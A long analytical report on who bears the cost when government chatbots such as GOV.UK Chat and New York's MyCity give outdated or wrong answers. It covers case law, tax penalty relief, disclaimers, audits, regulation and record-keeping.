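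Rivers awarded Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. In effect, they gave Moffatt the refund the chatbot had described, although Rivers framed them as compensation for negligence. The refund and the compensation are the same amount if Moffatt would otherwise have applied for the reduced fare before flying.

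The decision doesn't explain why the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot may have described an old policy or one that Air Canada never had, but the difference didn't matter to Moffatt's claim. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent policies.

A claim against a government would be harder. In a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Other courts don't have to follow it. The duty of care in that case rested on a commercial relationship, which a pensioner asking about a heating payment doesn't have with the state. An airline can also choose to honour a fare its chatbot made up, but a benefits agency usually can't pay someone the law excludes.

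In *R. v. Imperial Tobacco Canada* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal government's statements to the general public about low-tar cigarettes did not create a duty of care to individual smokers. A chatbot's reply to one person's question looks more like individual advice than those statements did, so a claimant could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. She would still have to show that the agency had been careless, which would probably be easy if the chatbot had been giving an old rule for three months, and difficult if the rule had changed that morning.

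### Wrong advice and the US Treasury

The main U.S. precedents on official advice are decades older than chatbots. One is the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945, farmers in Idaho applied to a government-owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they were reseeding 400 of the acres on land already sown with winter wheat, and the agents said the whole crop was insurable. But a regulation published seven weeks earlier excluded reseeded wheat. Drought destroyed most of the crop that July, and the corporation refused to pay for the reseeded part.

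The farmers won in the Idaho courts but lost in the Supreme Court, five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter accepted that they had reasonably believed the agents and could probably have recovered from a private insurer. But he quoted an older opinion that "Men must turn square corners when they deal with the Government". The published regulation bound everyone, including people who had never heard of it, and an agent couldn't widen the insurance Congress had authorised.

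In dissent, Justice Robert Jackson thought it absurd to assume that farmers read the *Federal Register*, where the government publishes its regulations. A farmer who kept up with it, he wrote, would never have time to plant any crops. He also saw "no reason why the square corners should constitute a one-way street". His objection applies well to chatbots, because agencies offer them so that people don't have to read the rules themselves.

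The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) involved an outdated rule. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension. Until 1982, he would have lost it only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. Congress then changed the rule so that one such year was enough.

In 1986, Richmond was driving a school bus and had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing his pension. The specialist told him the old rule and gave him a form stating it, which had been accurate when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published it in 1981. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, exceeded the current limit, and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

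Richmond asked the courts to apply estoppel, which stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed it. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion relied on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, under which money can leave the Treasury only as a statute allows. Congress had set aside money for pensions that met the statutory conditions, and Richmond's did not meet them. Kennedy reasoned that if an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could spend money that Congress had refused to spend.

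Kennedy also noted that Congress lets people sue the government for some wrongs by its employees, but not for misrepresentation. He warned that allowing estoppel could bring endless lawsuits over "real and imagined claims of misinformation", and that agencies might respond by giving the public less information.

Chatbots strengthen some of the practical reasons against compensating people who relied on a wrong answer, and weaken others. A single outdated answer can reach thousands of people, so compensation could cost far more than it would for one specialist's mistake. An agency that had to pay that much might well close its chatbot. But a saved transcript makes it much easier to separate real claims from imagined ones, if the agency keeps it or the user takes a copy. And if the agency never pays for outdated answers, it has less reason to spend money on preventing them.

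Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but disagreed with the constitutional argument. He thought the Appropriations Clause was irrelevant because Congress had already appropriated the money for disability pensions, and the dispute was about the rules for paying it. His view would give courts somewhat more freedom to decide when an agency's misinformation should count in a claimant's favor. Justices Thurgood Marshall and William Brennan would have ruled for Richmond.

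Richmond's figures also show how much the choice of remedy matters. Holding the government to its advice would have given him the $3,993 in pension payments he lost. Compensation would have aimed to leave him as well off as if he had received the right advice, worked less overtime and kept his pension. If he had earned $12,494, his yearly average from 1982 to 1985, his wages and the lost pension would have come to about $16,500, less than the $19,936 he actually earned. He might therefore have been entitled to little or nothing, although he could perhaps have worked some overtime without reaching the earnings limit.

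The ruling covers only claims for money from the federal Treasury, and the Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other cases. Agencies still cite the ruling to refuse payments, as OPM did in a dispute over a federal employee's annual leave. The Appropriations Clause doesn't apply to cities and states, but many have similar rules. New York's courts allow estoppel against public bodies only in the rarest cases, so the café owner would probably lose too.

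Congress has made exceptions. If a Social Security employee's wrong information leads someone not to apply for a benefit, the law can treat that person as having applied on the day they received the information. That would be a good remedy for people wrongly told by a chatbot that they are ineligible. But the law requires the misinformation to come from an officer or employee of the agency, which a language model is not.

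### Relief from tax penalties

Congress made another exception for tax penalties in 1988. Under section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice, but not the tax itself, if three conditions are met. An IRS officer or employee must have given the advice in an official capacity, in reply to the taxpayer's specific written request. The taxpayer must have reasonably relied on the advice, and must have supplied adequate and accurate information.

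A typed conversation with a chatbot is in writing, and the user's question is arguably a specific request. The difficulty is again showing that the advice came from an officer or employee. For a scripted chatbot, a taxpayer could argue that an official wrote the reply and the software only delivered it. That argument is weaker for a chatbot that uses a language model, because no employee wrote or read the answer. Users of the newer chatbots could therefore have less protection, even when the answers sound more like personal advice.

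The information condition would also cause problems. A user who asks whether she can claim a deduction, without mentioning a fact that disqualifies her, hasn't given adequate information. If the chatbot never asked for that fact, she could reply that she didn't know it mattered.

The Treasury's regulations treat a new statute or regulation as notice that earlier advice may no longer hold. A taxpayer who receives a correct answer in March therefore can't rely on it for a continuing arrangement after the law changes in April. Her case is much better if the chatbot gave her the old rule in May, because the answer was already wrong when she received it. She would need to show the date of the conversation.

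Taxpayers can also avoid many penalties if they had reasonable cause for a mistake and acted in good faith. In October 2021, the IRS announced that reasonable, good-faith reliance on its published frequently asked questions (FAQs) could meet this test, even if an answer later proved wrong. It also began keeping dated copies of some FAQs so taxpayers could prove what an earlier version had said. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's reply, even though it isn't an FAQ, because someone who asks the tax authority's own tool and follows its answer has tried to get the tax right. A transcript would make the claim far easier to prove.

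### The UK and Canada

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, English courts can hold a public body to a statement if going back on it would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. In the tax case *ex parte MFK Underwriting* (1990), the High Court held that taxpayers could rely on the tax authority's statement only if they had disclosed all the relevant facts and the statement was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification".

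Few chatbot answers would meet that standard. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the £33,000 pension included a relevant qualification, a suggestion to check the income threshold. A pensioner who hadn't mentioned her rental income would also have failed to disclose the facts. The answer about the house is a better candidate, because the chatbot apparently gave a flat "no" and the giver might not have made the gift otherwise.

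HMRC accepts that wrong advice can sometimes bind it, under conditions much like those the courts apply. But the Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, so HMRC could reply that it never gave the advice. Richmond faced the same argument. The board that first heard his appeal pointed out that the Navy, not OPM, had misinformed him, and presumed that OPM would have told him about the new law. But the outdated form he had was an OPM form.

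In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), a case about tax residence, the UK Supreme Court accepted that published guidance can also create a legitimate expectation in principle, but most of the judges found the guidance too unclear to support the taxpayers' reading. If a chatbot accurately repeats outdated guidance, the user may therefore do better to base a claim on the official page than on the chatbot's summary.

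Claimants sometimes succeed. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the High Court ruled against the government's attempt to recover a benefit overpayment from a woman who had questioned the payments herself. Officials had told her she was entitled to them. Someone who asked a chatbot once would have a weaker case.

British taxpayers are more reliably protected against penalties, because they can be penalised for a mistake in a tax return only if they were careless or acted deliberately. The maximum penalty for a careless mistake is normally 30% of the unpaid tax, or £60 on a £200 winter fuel charge. A pensioner who followed an official chatbot's answer could argue that she had taken reasonable care. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the answers, but warns that taxpayers are responsible for complying with the tax rules.

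British claimants can seek compensation through the complaints system instead of suing. HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions can make payments for their own mistakes, and a dissatisfied claimant can ask an MP to refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The payments are discretionary, and the departments may not accept responsibility for a wrong answer from another body's chatbot.

Canadian courts use the doctrine of legitimate expectation to protect fair procedure, such as a promised hearing, but not to grant a benefit or tax result that the law excludes. Canada's taxpayer relief rules help more because they let the Canada Revenue Agency cancel penalties and interest. The agency's information circular lists errors in public material that led people to file or pay incorrectly as one reason to do so. A wrong answer from the agency's own chatbot, Charlie, seems to fit that description,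 whether a person or software wrote it. The agency has discretion in each case, but it can't use these rules to cancel the tax itself.

The position in the three countries is roughly this:

| After an official's wrong advice | Tax itself | Penalties | Interest on the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Still due | Cancelled if the advice meets the conditions, or if the taxpayer had reasonable cause | Generally still due |
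| United Kingdom | Due, unless a legitimate expectation claim succeeds | Usually none if the taxpayer took reasonable care | HMRC may give it up after its own mistake |
| Canada | Still due, apart from rare government orders | The agency may cancel them | The agency may cancel it |

The Canada Pension Plan goes further than any of these tax rules. If the minister is satisfied that erroneous advice caused someone to be denied a benefit, the minister must take appropriate action to put that person in the position they would otherwise have been in. The law doesn't require the advice to be in writing or to come from an employee. Jackson, who dissented in 1947, might have welcomed such a provision, and Parliament could extend it to other benefits if it accepted the cost.

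### Blank and Osofsky on automated guidance

The American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied automated government guidance before it used generative AI. Their article *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) examined the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online questionnaire that answers users' questions about their own tax. They argued that it relied on "simplexity", meaning that it presented complicated law as if it were simple.

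Agencies' leaflets do this too, but Blank and Osofsky thought the online tool was more powerful because its answers were personal, immediate and unqualified. A tool that asks six questions and then answers "yes" seems to have checked for the exceptions a reader would wonder about after reading in a leaflet that a rule "generally" applies.

They also saw a fairness problem. A wealthy taxpayer can pay a lawyer for an opinion, which may support a defence against penalties if the opinion is wrong. Someone who can't afford a lawyer uses the free official tool and may have no comparable defence. The government would then be penalising people for following its own wrong answer while excusing those who followed a lawyer's. This is a strong argument for penalty relief, but not for cancelling the tax, which the wealthy taxpayer still has to pay.

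Blank and Osofsky later interviewed officials and surveyed these tools across the federal government for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. In June 2022, the Conference adopted Recommendation 2022-3 on automated legal guidance, advising agencies to keep the tools up to date, link to the underlying law, explain the tools' limits, and let users obtain a dated, time-stamped written record of the conversation. Such a record could show which rule was in force when the user asked.

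The Conference recommended that each agency consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool should be a defence against penalties or other consequences, and tell users prominently what it had decided. This notice would be useful even if the agency decided against a defence, because users who knew they had no protection could decide whether their question was worth a phone call or a professional's fee.

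Agencies don't have to follow the Conference's recommendations, and their practice since then has been uneven. America.gov links its answers to official sources, as the Conference advised. But the IRS lacks reliable data on how well its chatbots work, so it would struggle to estimate how much a reliance defence would cost. Neither example shows what a user can claim after a wrong answer.

### Should a disclaimer defeat reliance?

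Most government chatbots come with a disclaimer, as MyCity did, and an agency will point to it if a user complains.

*Moffatt* doesn't decide how much such a notice counts. Air Canada mentioned terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions, but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers held that the airline hadn't proved a contractual defence. In a mailing-list exchange that Daly forwarded, another lawyer asked what the terms were and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer. Rivers's view of the linked page suggests some scepticism about leaving customers to check, but it concerned a link rather than a warning.

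English courts have ruled both ways on whether a disclaimer protects someone who gives wrong information. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a credit reference "without responsibility", and the House of Lords held that these words protected it. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the same court refused to let a surveyor use a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house who had relied on his valuation. The judges asked whether the two sides had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could realistically have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear the loss.

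On those questions, a pensioner using GOV.UK Chat resembles the house buyer more than the bank's business client. She can't negotiate the disclaimer, she may not be able to afford an adviser, and a £200 mistake matters more to her than to the Treasury. The difficulty of the task favours the government, since it can't be expected to foresee every question, and so does the fact that she pays nothing for the answer. But the reasonableness of the disclaimer matters only if she first establishes that the agency would otherwise owe her a duty of care.

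There is a good argument for letting a specific warning count. If a chatbot tells a user that the rules for immigrants changed in July and that it couldn't confirm the new ones, she has a clear reason to check before acting. But she can follow a general notice only by looking up every rule herself, which defeats the purpose of the chatbot. General notices also seem to have little effect on what people do, so it would be unrealistic to assume that she weighed the notice and accepted the risk.

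The effect of a disclaimer should also depend on the remedy. Penalties punish carelessness, and following an official tool's specific answer isn't careless merely because a banner above it advised caution. A disclaimer should therefore rarely defeat penalty relief unless the user ignored a warning about the very point she relied on. The case for letting a disclaimer defeat compensation is stronger, because the public would be paying for an error she might have caught. A disclaimer makes no difference to the tax or wage itself, which is usually due either way.

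### A missed deadline in New South Wales

ChatGPT, a general assistant, made a costlier error in Australia. According to the Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an AI incident register entry based on a news report, the workplace safety regulator SafeWork NSW seized $80,000 worth of imported fireworks from a business in Parkes. The business wanted the state's Industrial Relations Commission to review the seizure and asked ChatGPT how to apply. A day before the deadline, the business emailed its application to the address ChatGPT gave. The address didn't exist, and the business received no delivery-failure notice.

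Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. He described the case as "a fairly straightforward demonstration" of the risk of relying on a chatbot without enough verification. The business now stands to lose the fireworks and pay more than $100,000 to have them destroyed. The wrong address deprived it only of the chance of a review, and it might have lost that review anyway.

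ChatGPT isn't a government chatbot, and the Commission hadn't invited anyone to use it. If the Commission's own chatbot had supplied the address, the business could have argued that the Commission caused the delay. The address may never have existed, so it isn't clear that the error involved a change. But agencies do change addresses and procedures, and relying on outdated ones would produce the same result.

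Deadlines for these reviews can be short. The limit is 14 days for a SafeWork improvement notice, a related kind of order, according to *Provisional Improvement Notice Received 03.10.2025* (2025), published by the FBEU, the state's firefighters' union. Someone who discovers an error after two weeks may be too late to request a review, even if the error is easy to correct.

Another Australian applicant got more time after filing with the wrong tribunal. In *Alyeesha Hall v Matic Transport Pty Ltd* (2026), a worker dismissed on 20 August 2025 first filed her unfair dismissal claim with Western Australia's state tribunal. She didn't file with the federal Fair Work Commission, which normally allows 21 days, until 24 November, about 75 days late. The Commission found her blameless for the delay and accepted the claim. The fireworks business, by contrast, had sent its email on time. The two cases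 arose under different laws and hers didn't involve a chatbot, but they suggest that the reason for a late application can matter more than how late it is.

Tribunals also increasingly expect people to check what AI tells them. Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case to disclose this and check that the material is accurate, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. That is a fair demand of someone submitting a legal argument, but less obviously fair to a person who has asked an official chatbot where to send a form.

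Of the four remedies, more time is the easiest to justify after an official chatbot's mistake. Accepting a late application or appeal doesn't commit the government to paying anything the law forbids, because the person still has to qualify or win the appeal. A tribunal would also have to consider whether the delay may harm the other side, such as an employer whose witnesses have left. A legislature could deal with most cases by adding wrong information from an official chatbot to the accepted reasons for a late claim and asking for a dated copy of the answer as proof.

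## Who in government is responsible

Four organisations have a part in GOV.UK Chat's reply to a pensioner's question about the winter fuel payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays the money, and HMRC takes it back from people with higher incomes. The Government Digital Service (GDS) maintains the public guide and runs the chatbot, and the AI company Anthropic supplies the language model. If the reply is out of date, responsibility depends on where the outdated rule came from.

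| Source of the old rule | Who could have prevented it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Official page | The department that owns the rule, and the page's editors | Prepare the new text before the effective date |
| Index | The chatbot team | Compare the index with the live pages |
| Choice of version | The chatbot team and the page's editors | Store the dates when each version applied, and filter by them |
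| Model's memory | The chatbot team, and to some extent the supplier | Give the model the right documents, and train it to follow them |
| Stored reply | The chatbot team | Review or delete saved replies when a rule changes |

The supplier has the least control. Anthropic can't know that a heating payment has changed if GOV.UK's own page still has the old amount.

Responsibility for the page itself is often divided. According to *Manage existing GOV.UK content*, editors at the Government Digital Service (GDS) maintain GOV.UK's "mainstream" pages, such as the winter fuel guide, and usually change them when a department asks. Under GDS's *Fact checking content on GOV.UK* (2017), GDS is responsible for the wording of these pages and the department's expert is responsible for the facts. The expert comments only on the part that has changed and has to raise any other mistake as a new request.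 In another GDS outline of the process, the fact check is optional.

This division helps explain how GOV.UK can give two different months for the start of the double winter fuel deductions. HMRC knows which month is right and can correct its own policy paper, but GDS maintains the guide. The chatbot team has both pages in its index but no authority to choose between them. Anyone in the three teams could notice the contradiction, but nobody seems to be responsible for looking for it.

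Reorganisations make it harder to find out who is responsible for a page. *Content isn't static* (Wilson, 2026) describes an attempt to find the owners of pages that the Department for Business and Trade had flagged for review. Some subjects had moved to other departments, but their pages kept the old labels. Many of the people Wilson contacted didn't immediately recognise the pages as theirs and were wary of removing something they hadn't written, so the pages stayed live. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade appeared on GOV.UK in July 2026, so responsibility for some pages has probably moved again.

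### GOV.UK Chat's transparency record

The UK government requires central government organisations to publish a record for any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with citizens, with narrow exemptions such as national security. According to government guidance, one aim is to help senior officials "take meaningful accountability" for the tools.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) published its record for GOV.UK Chat on 7 October 2025. The record lists GDS's Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner. Leanne Cummings held that post in December 2025, according to a GDS blog. An MP or journalist with a complaint therefore knows whom to ask, but the director's authority covers the chatbot, not the benefit rules or the pages that other departments write.

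Even within the Government Digital Service (GDS), staff in two programmes may need to find out why a page update failed to reach the chatbot's index. GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a page for technical staff, describes the chatbot team as unusual because it sits outside the GOV.UK programme and escalates some problems differently.

According to the record, Anthropic's role was to give general advice and engineering support. DSIT's privacy notice for the chatbot states that the model runs in an Amazon account controlled by GDS and that Anthropic has no access to the questions or answers. This protects users, but it means only GDS can spot a pattern of outdated answers.

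The record's entry under "Appeals and review" reads "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." The entry also describes the chatbot as only summarising guidance. This is reasonable for someone who goes on to claim, because if DWP refuses her Pension Credit, she can challenge the refusal whatever the chatbot told her.

The reasoning fails if the chatbot's answer stops someone from claiming. If the chatbot wrongly tells a pensioner that she is ineligible, she may never apply, so DWP makes no decision and she has nothing to appeal. She loses the same money as someone whose claim DWP wrongly refused, but she gets no letter giving reasons and a deadline for challenging them.

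The record also describes the answers as "personalised", which fits poorly with calling them summaries. Public Sector Network argues in a commentary that the clearer and more personal an answer is, the more reasonable it is for the user to assume that someone has already done the important interpretation. A pensioner who asks whether she must repay money and reads "No" has received something very close to advice, although GDS maintains that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice".

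GDS leaves most of the checking to the user. The record's entry on human review describes how users can follow the links to verify the answer. The chatbot's terms from DSIT make users responsible for checking that its answers are accurate. The wider terms in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2025) don't guarantee that the information is current, and they exclude liability for lost benefits as far as the law allows. Few people open source links, and opening one doesn't help if the official page is out of date.

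For most bad answers, a correction process would be a better remedy than a formal appeal, because there is no decision to overturn. A user would report the answer, and a named team would check it against the law by a set deadline, correct the source and contact others who had received the same answer. The record could state who runs this process and how to reach them.

The record is out of date. It describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which GDS would remove their access. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that by the chatbot's launch in May 2026, the app had 563,000 registered users who could choose to turn it on. GDS also hopes the chatbot will move from giving answers to "performing actions", as Biometric Update reported. If it starts submitting claims for people, the record's "no decisions" entry will be much harder to defend.

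Parliament can also make ministers answer for the chatbot, though not always in detail. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a question from February 2026 about the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's information. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the government assessed the chatbot through user testing and independent evaluation, and that all its answers came from GOV.UK guidance. She gave no accuracy figure and didn't mention what happens when the guidance is wrong.

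### The audit of MyCity

The most thorough public audit of a government chatbot's management is the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). It covers the whole MyCity programme, on which the technology office (OTI) had spent more than $100 million by October 2025, through over 120 agreements and about 50 vendors. OTI had requested another $81 million. The chatbot accounted for only a small part of the spending.

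OTI paid one contractor, Innovative Business Concepts, $2.5 million for planning and design. The auditors spent months asking for the roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates listed in the contracts, but OTI produced no evidence that the contractor had delivered them. OTI replied that it had never expected a single master plan, because it was developing MyCity in short cycles and adjusting the plans as it went. That is a normal way to build software, but it doesn't explain why the city couldn't show that it had received documents it had paid for.

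The auditors also tested the chatbot by asking about a restaurant's rubbish. It first replied that it had no information, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Changing "kid 5 year old" to "5 year old kid" turned an uninformative reply about summer camps into a useful one, and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors worried that these inconsistencies would particularly affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

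OTI claimed accuracy above 95%, but the New York City Comptroller found that it had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. When the auditors divided by questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Their method may be too harsh, since it gives no credit for unrecorded questions. OTI's accuracy rate left out those questions, as well as answers it had labelled "Room for Improvement".

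The two sides disagreed about user feedback for a similar reason. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 of the answers, giving 50 a thumbs down. The auditors reported those 50 as 71% of the ratings, while OTI reported them as about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because people who get a bad answer may be more likely to leave a rating, and people who get an outdated answer may not know to complain.

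OTI's weekly report for August recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found them easily. The auditors thought some of the inconsistency might arise because OTI kept updating the chatbot's data. OTI attributed it to the nature of generative AI. Both could be right, but to tell whether an answer changed because the source was updated or by chance, staff would need to know which text the chatbot had used for each reply.

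The comptroller made seven recommendations. OTI should review whether to continue MyCity, write a detailed plan with costs, set up a dedicated management team, and hold vendors to their contracts. It should also add basic eligibility checks to childcare applications, meet the city's standards for website speed, and run structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws.

OTI disagreed with all seven and, according to the summary *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), "chose not to implement any changes". On chatbot testing, it replied that it already reviewed answers every week and ran adversarial tests. As evidence of the tests, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 exercise. OTI had a fair point that a few bad examples don't establish an overall error rate, but that is a reason to publish better tests.

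None of the seven recommendations called for OTI to check whether the chatbot's sources were current, so an agency could have followed them all and still told employers last year's minimum wage.

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for its minister, accepted the findings of the 2025 audit of the agency's phone lines and chatbot. It listed more phone staff, longer hours for live chat and more answered calls as improvements, but didn't mention the chatbot.

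### What ended the chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot stayed online for 22 months after newsrooms published their tests of it. Mayor Eric Adams defended it, and the city comptroller could recommend changes but couldn't force the Office of Technology and Innovation to make them.

The city took the chatbot down about five weeks after the audit, shortly after Mamdani became mayor. His spokesperson told The Markup that the decision came from the newsrooms' reporting. She didn't cite the audit, though it may have helped confirm the decision.

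The saving was about 0.004% of the city's budget gap, and Mamdani acknowledged that it couldn't close the gap. He most likely dropped the chatbot because press tests had shown its faults, the budget gave him an occasion to act, and he had no stake in defending his predecessor's project. Elections are an unreliable way to correct a chatbot, since its next outdated answer may come four years before the next election.

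### What the law requires

None of the main rules on government chatbots expressly requires their answers to be current.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A public agency can be the provider if it commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name. A chatbot could meet this requirement and still give last year's tax rates. The Act sets accuracy standards for "high-risk" systems, including those that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, but a chatbot that only explains the rules would usually fall outside that category.

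US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before launch, continued monitoring, and a chance for affected people to seek human review. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency could argue that its chatbot only informs the public and that officials make the decisions, much the same reasoning as in the British record.

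Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, comes closer to a duty about what chatbots say. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". This could help when a chatbot retrieves conflicting pages. It would do little when the chatbot retrieves only an outdated page, because nothing in it looks uncertain.

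New York City's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year. The law covers only tools that are involved in agency decision-making and meet other criteria, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024). A chatbot that explains rules could fall outside this definition. Agencies decide which of their own tools to report, and state auditors found tools at the education department that it had not reported. In August 2026, a follow-up audit found that the city had only partly carried out the state comptroller's 2023 recommendations on governing AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

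New York City may soon hold companies to stricter chatbot rules than it applies to itself. In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed a rule that would require businesses to disclose customer service chatbots, offer customers a person instead, and keep the chatbots from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A legislature could impose a similar duty on public bodies and define "incorrect" to include information based on superseded rules. It would need to allow a short period for corrections, because some laws take effect on the day they pass.

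### Supplier contracts

Contracts could give suppliers a reason to prevent outdated answers, but little about their terms is public. GOV.UK Chat's transparency record names the purchasing route, the "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", but not who pays if an answer is wrong. The New York audit discusses missing plans and late features but mentions no contract term that made a vendor liable for the chatbot's answers.

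AI companies' standard terms generally make the customer responsible for checking the output. Anthropic, for example, has warned in its commercial terms that factual statements in its models' output may not reflect recent events. A government is large enough to negotiate different terms, but it would make little sense for Anthropic to accept liability for a page that GDS forgot to update.

A sensible contract would make each party liable for what it controls. The company that runs the index could guarantee to copy a changed page within an hour, with a penalty if it doesn't. The model supplier could give notice before changing or retiring a model, so the agency has time to repeat its tests. The agency would remain responsible for the official text and, to the public, for the chatbot's answers.

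American federal contracts already have one penalty related to content. Under Executive Order 14319, a supplier that breaks the order's requirements and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay the cost of removing its model. That money goes to the government, so it wouldn't compensate someone who acted on a wrong answer.

Agencies also need staff who understand what they have bought. Axios reports that when a lawyer challenged the algorithm Arkansas used to decide how much home care people received, the state had nobody who could explain how it worked until more than a year and a half after it came into use. The stakes are lower with a chatbot, but an official who can't explain where an answer came from can't tell whether a supplier, an editor or a colleague should fix it.

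### Records and corrections

To settle who was responsible for a particular answer, an agency would need to keep a few items together.

| What to keep | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The question, the answer and the time | What the chatbot told the user, and which rule was in force that day |
| The retrieved passages, with the page's version | Whether the chatbot had the right text |
| When the page changed and when the index copied it | Whether the page or the index was late |
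| The model and instructions in use | Whether a software change might have caused the error |

With these records, New York's staff could have found out why MyCity gave the minimum wage as $15 after it had risen to $16. If both the retrieved passage and the live page had the old figure, the editors had not updated the page. If only the passage had the old figure, the index was out of date. If the passage had the new figure, the model had failed to use it.

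GOV.UK Chat keeps questions, answers and details of each model response for 12 months. It isn't clear whether those details include the exact passages or the version of the page they came from. Users can ask for a copy of their personal data, which should help someone who didn't take a screenshot.

Keeping conversations for twelve months is also short for tax questions. Someone who asked in May 2026 about tax for 2026-27 may not file an online return until January 2028, eight months after GDS deletes the conversation. Keeping records longer would increase the risk to privacy, particularly if people mention their health or finances. GDS could reduce that risk by giving users a dated copy of the conversation and keeping only the answer and source version beyond twelve months.

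Staff could use the same records to warn people. If an index contained an old benefit amount for ten days and 20 people a day asked about it, staff would have 200 conversations to check. They could search for answers that used the old passage, exclude those about earlier periods, and send the remaining users a correction. GOV.UK Chat groups conversations under a code linked to the user's sign-in, so GDS could probably put the correction in the user's conversation history. The government also plans personalised notifications for the app, according to Government Transformation's *AI-powered GOV.UK Chat to streamline access to public services*. GDS might first need to change its privacy notice, which doesn't list correcting past answers among its reasons for keeping the data.

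No agency appears to have publicly reported sending such a correction. The Government Digital Service reviews conversation logs to find failures and improve GOV.UK Chat for later users. New York changed MyCity's answers and disclaimer after the newsrooms' tests, but there is no sign that it contacted earlier users. Its promise to delete user data within 30 days would have made contacting them difficult. When Entrepreneur found the outdated minimum wage on 5 April 2024, the city should already have deleted most conversations from January and February, including those of any employers who had been underpaying their staff since New Year.
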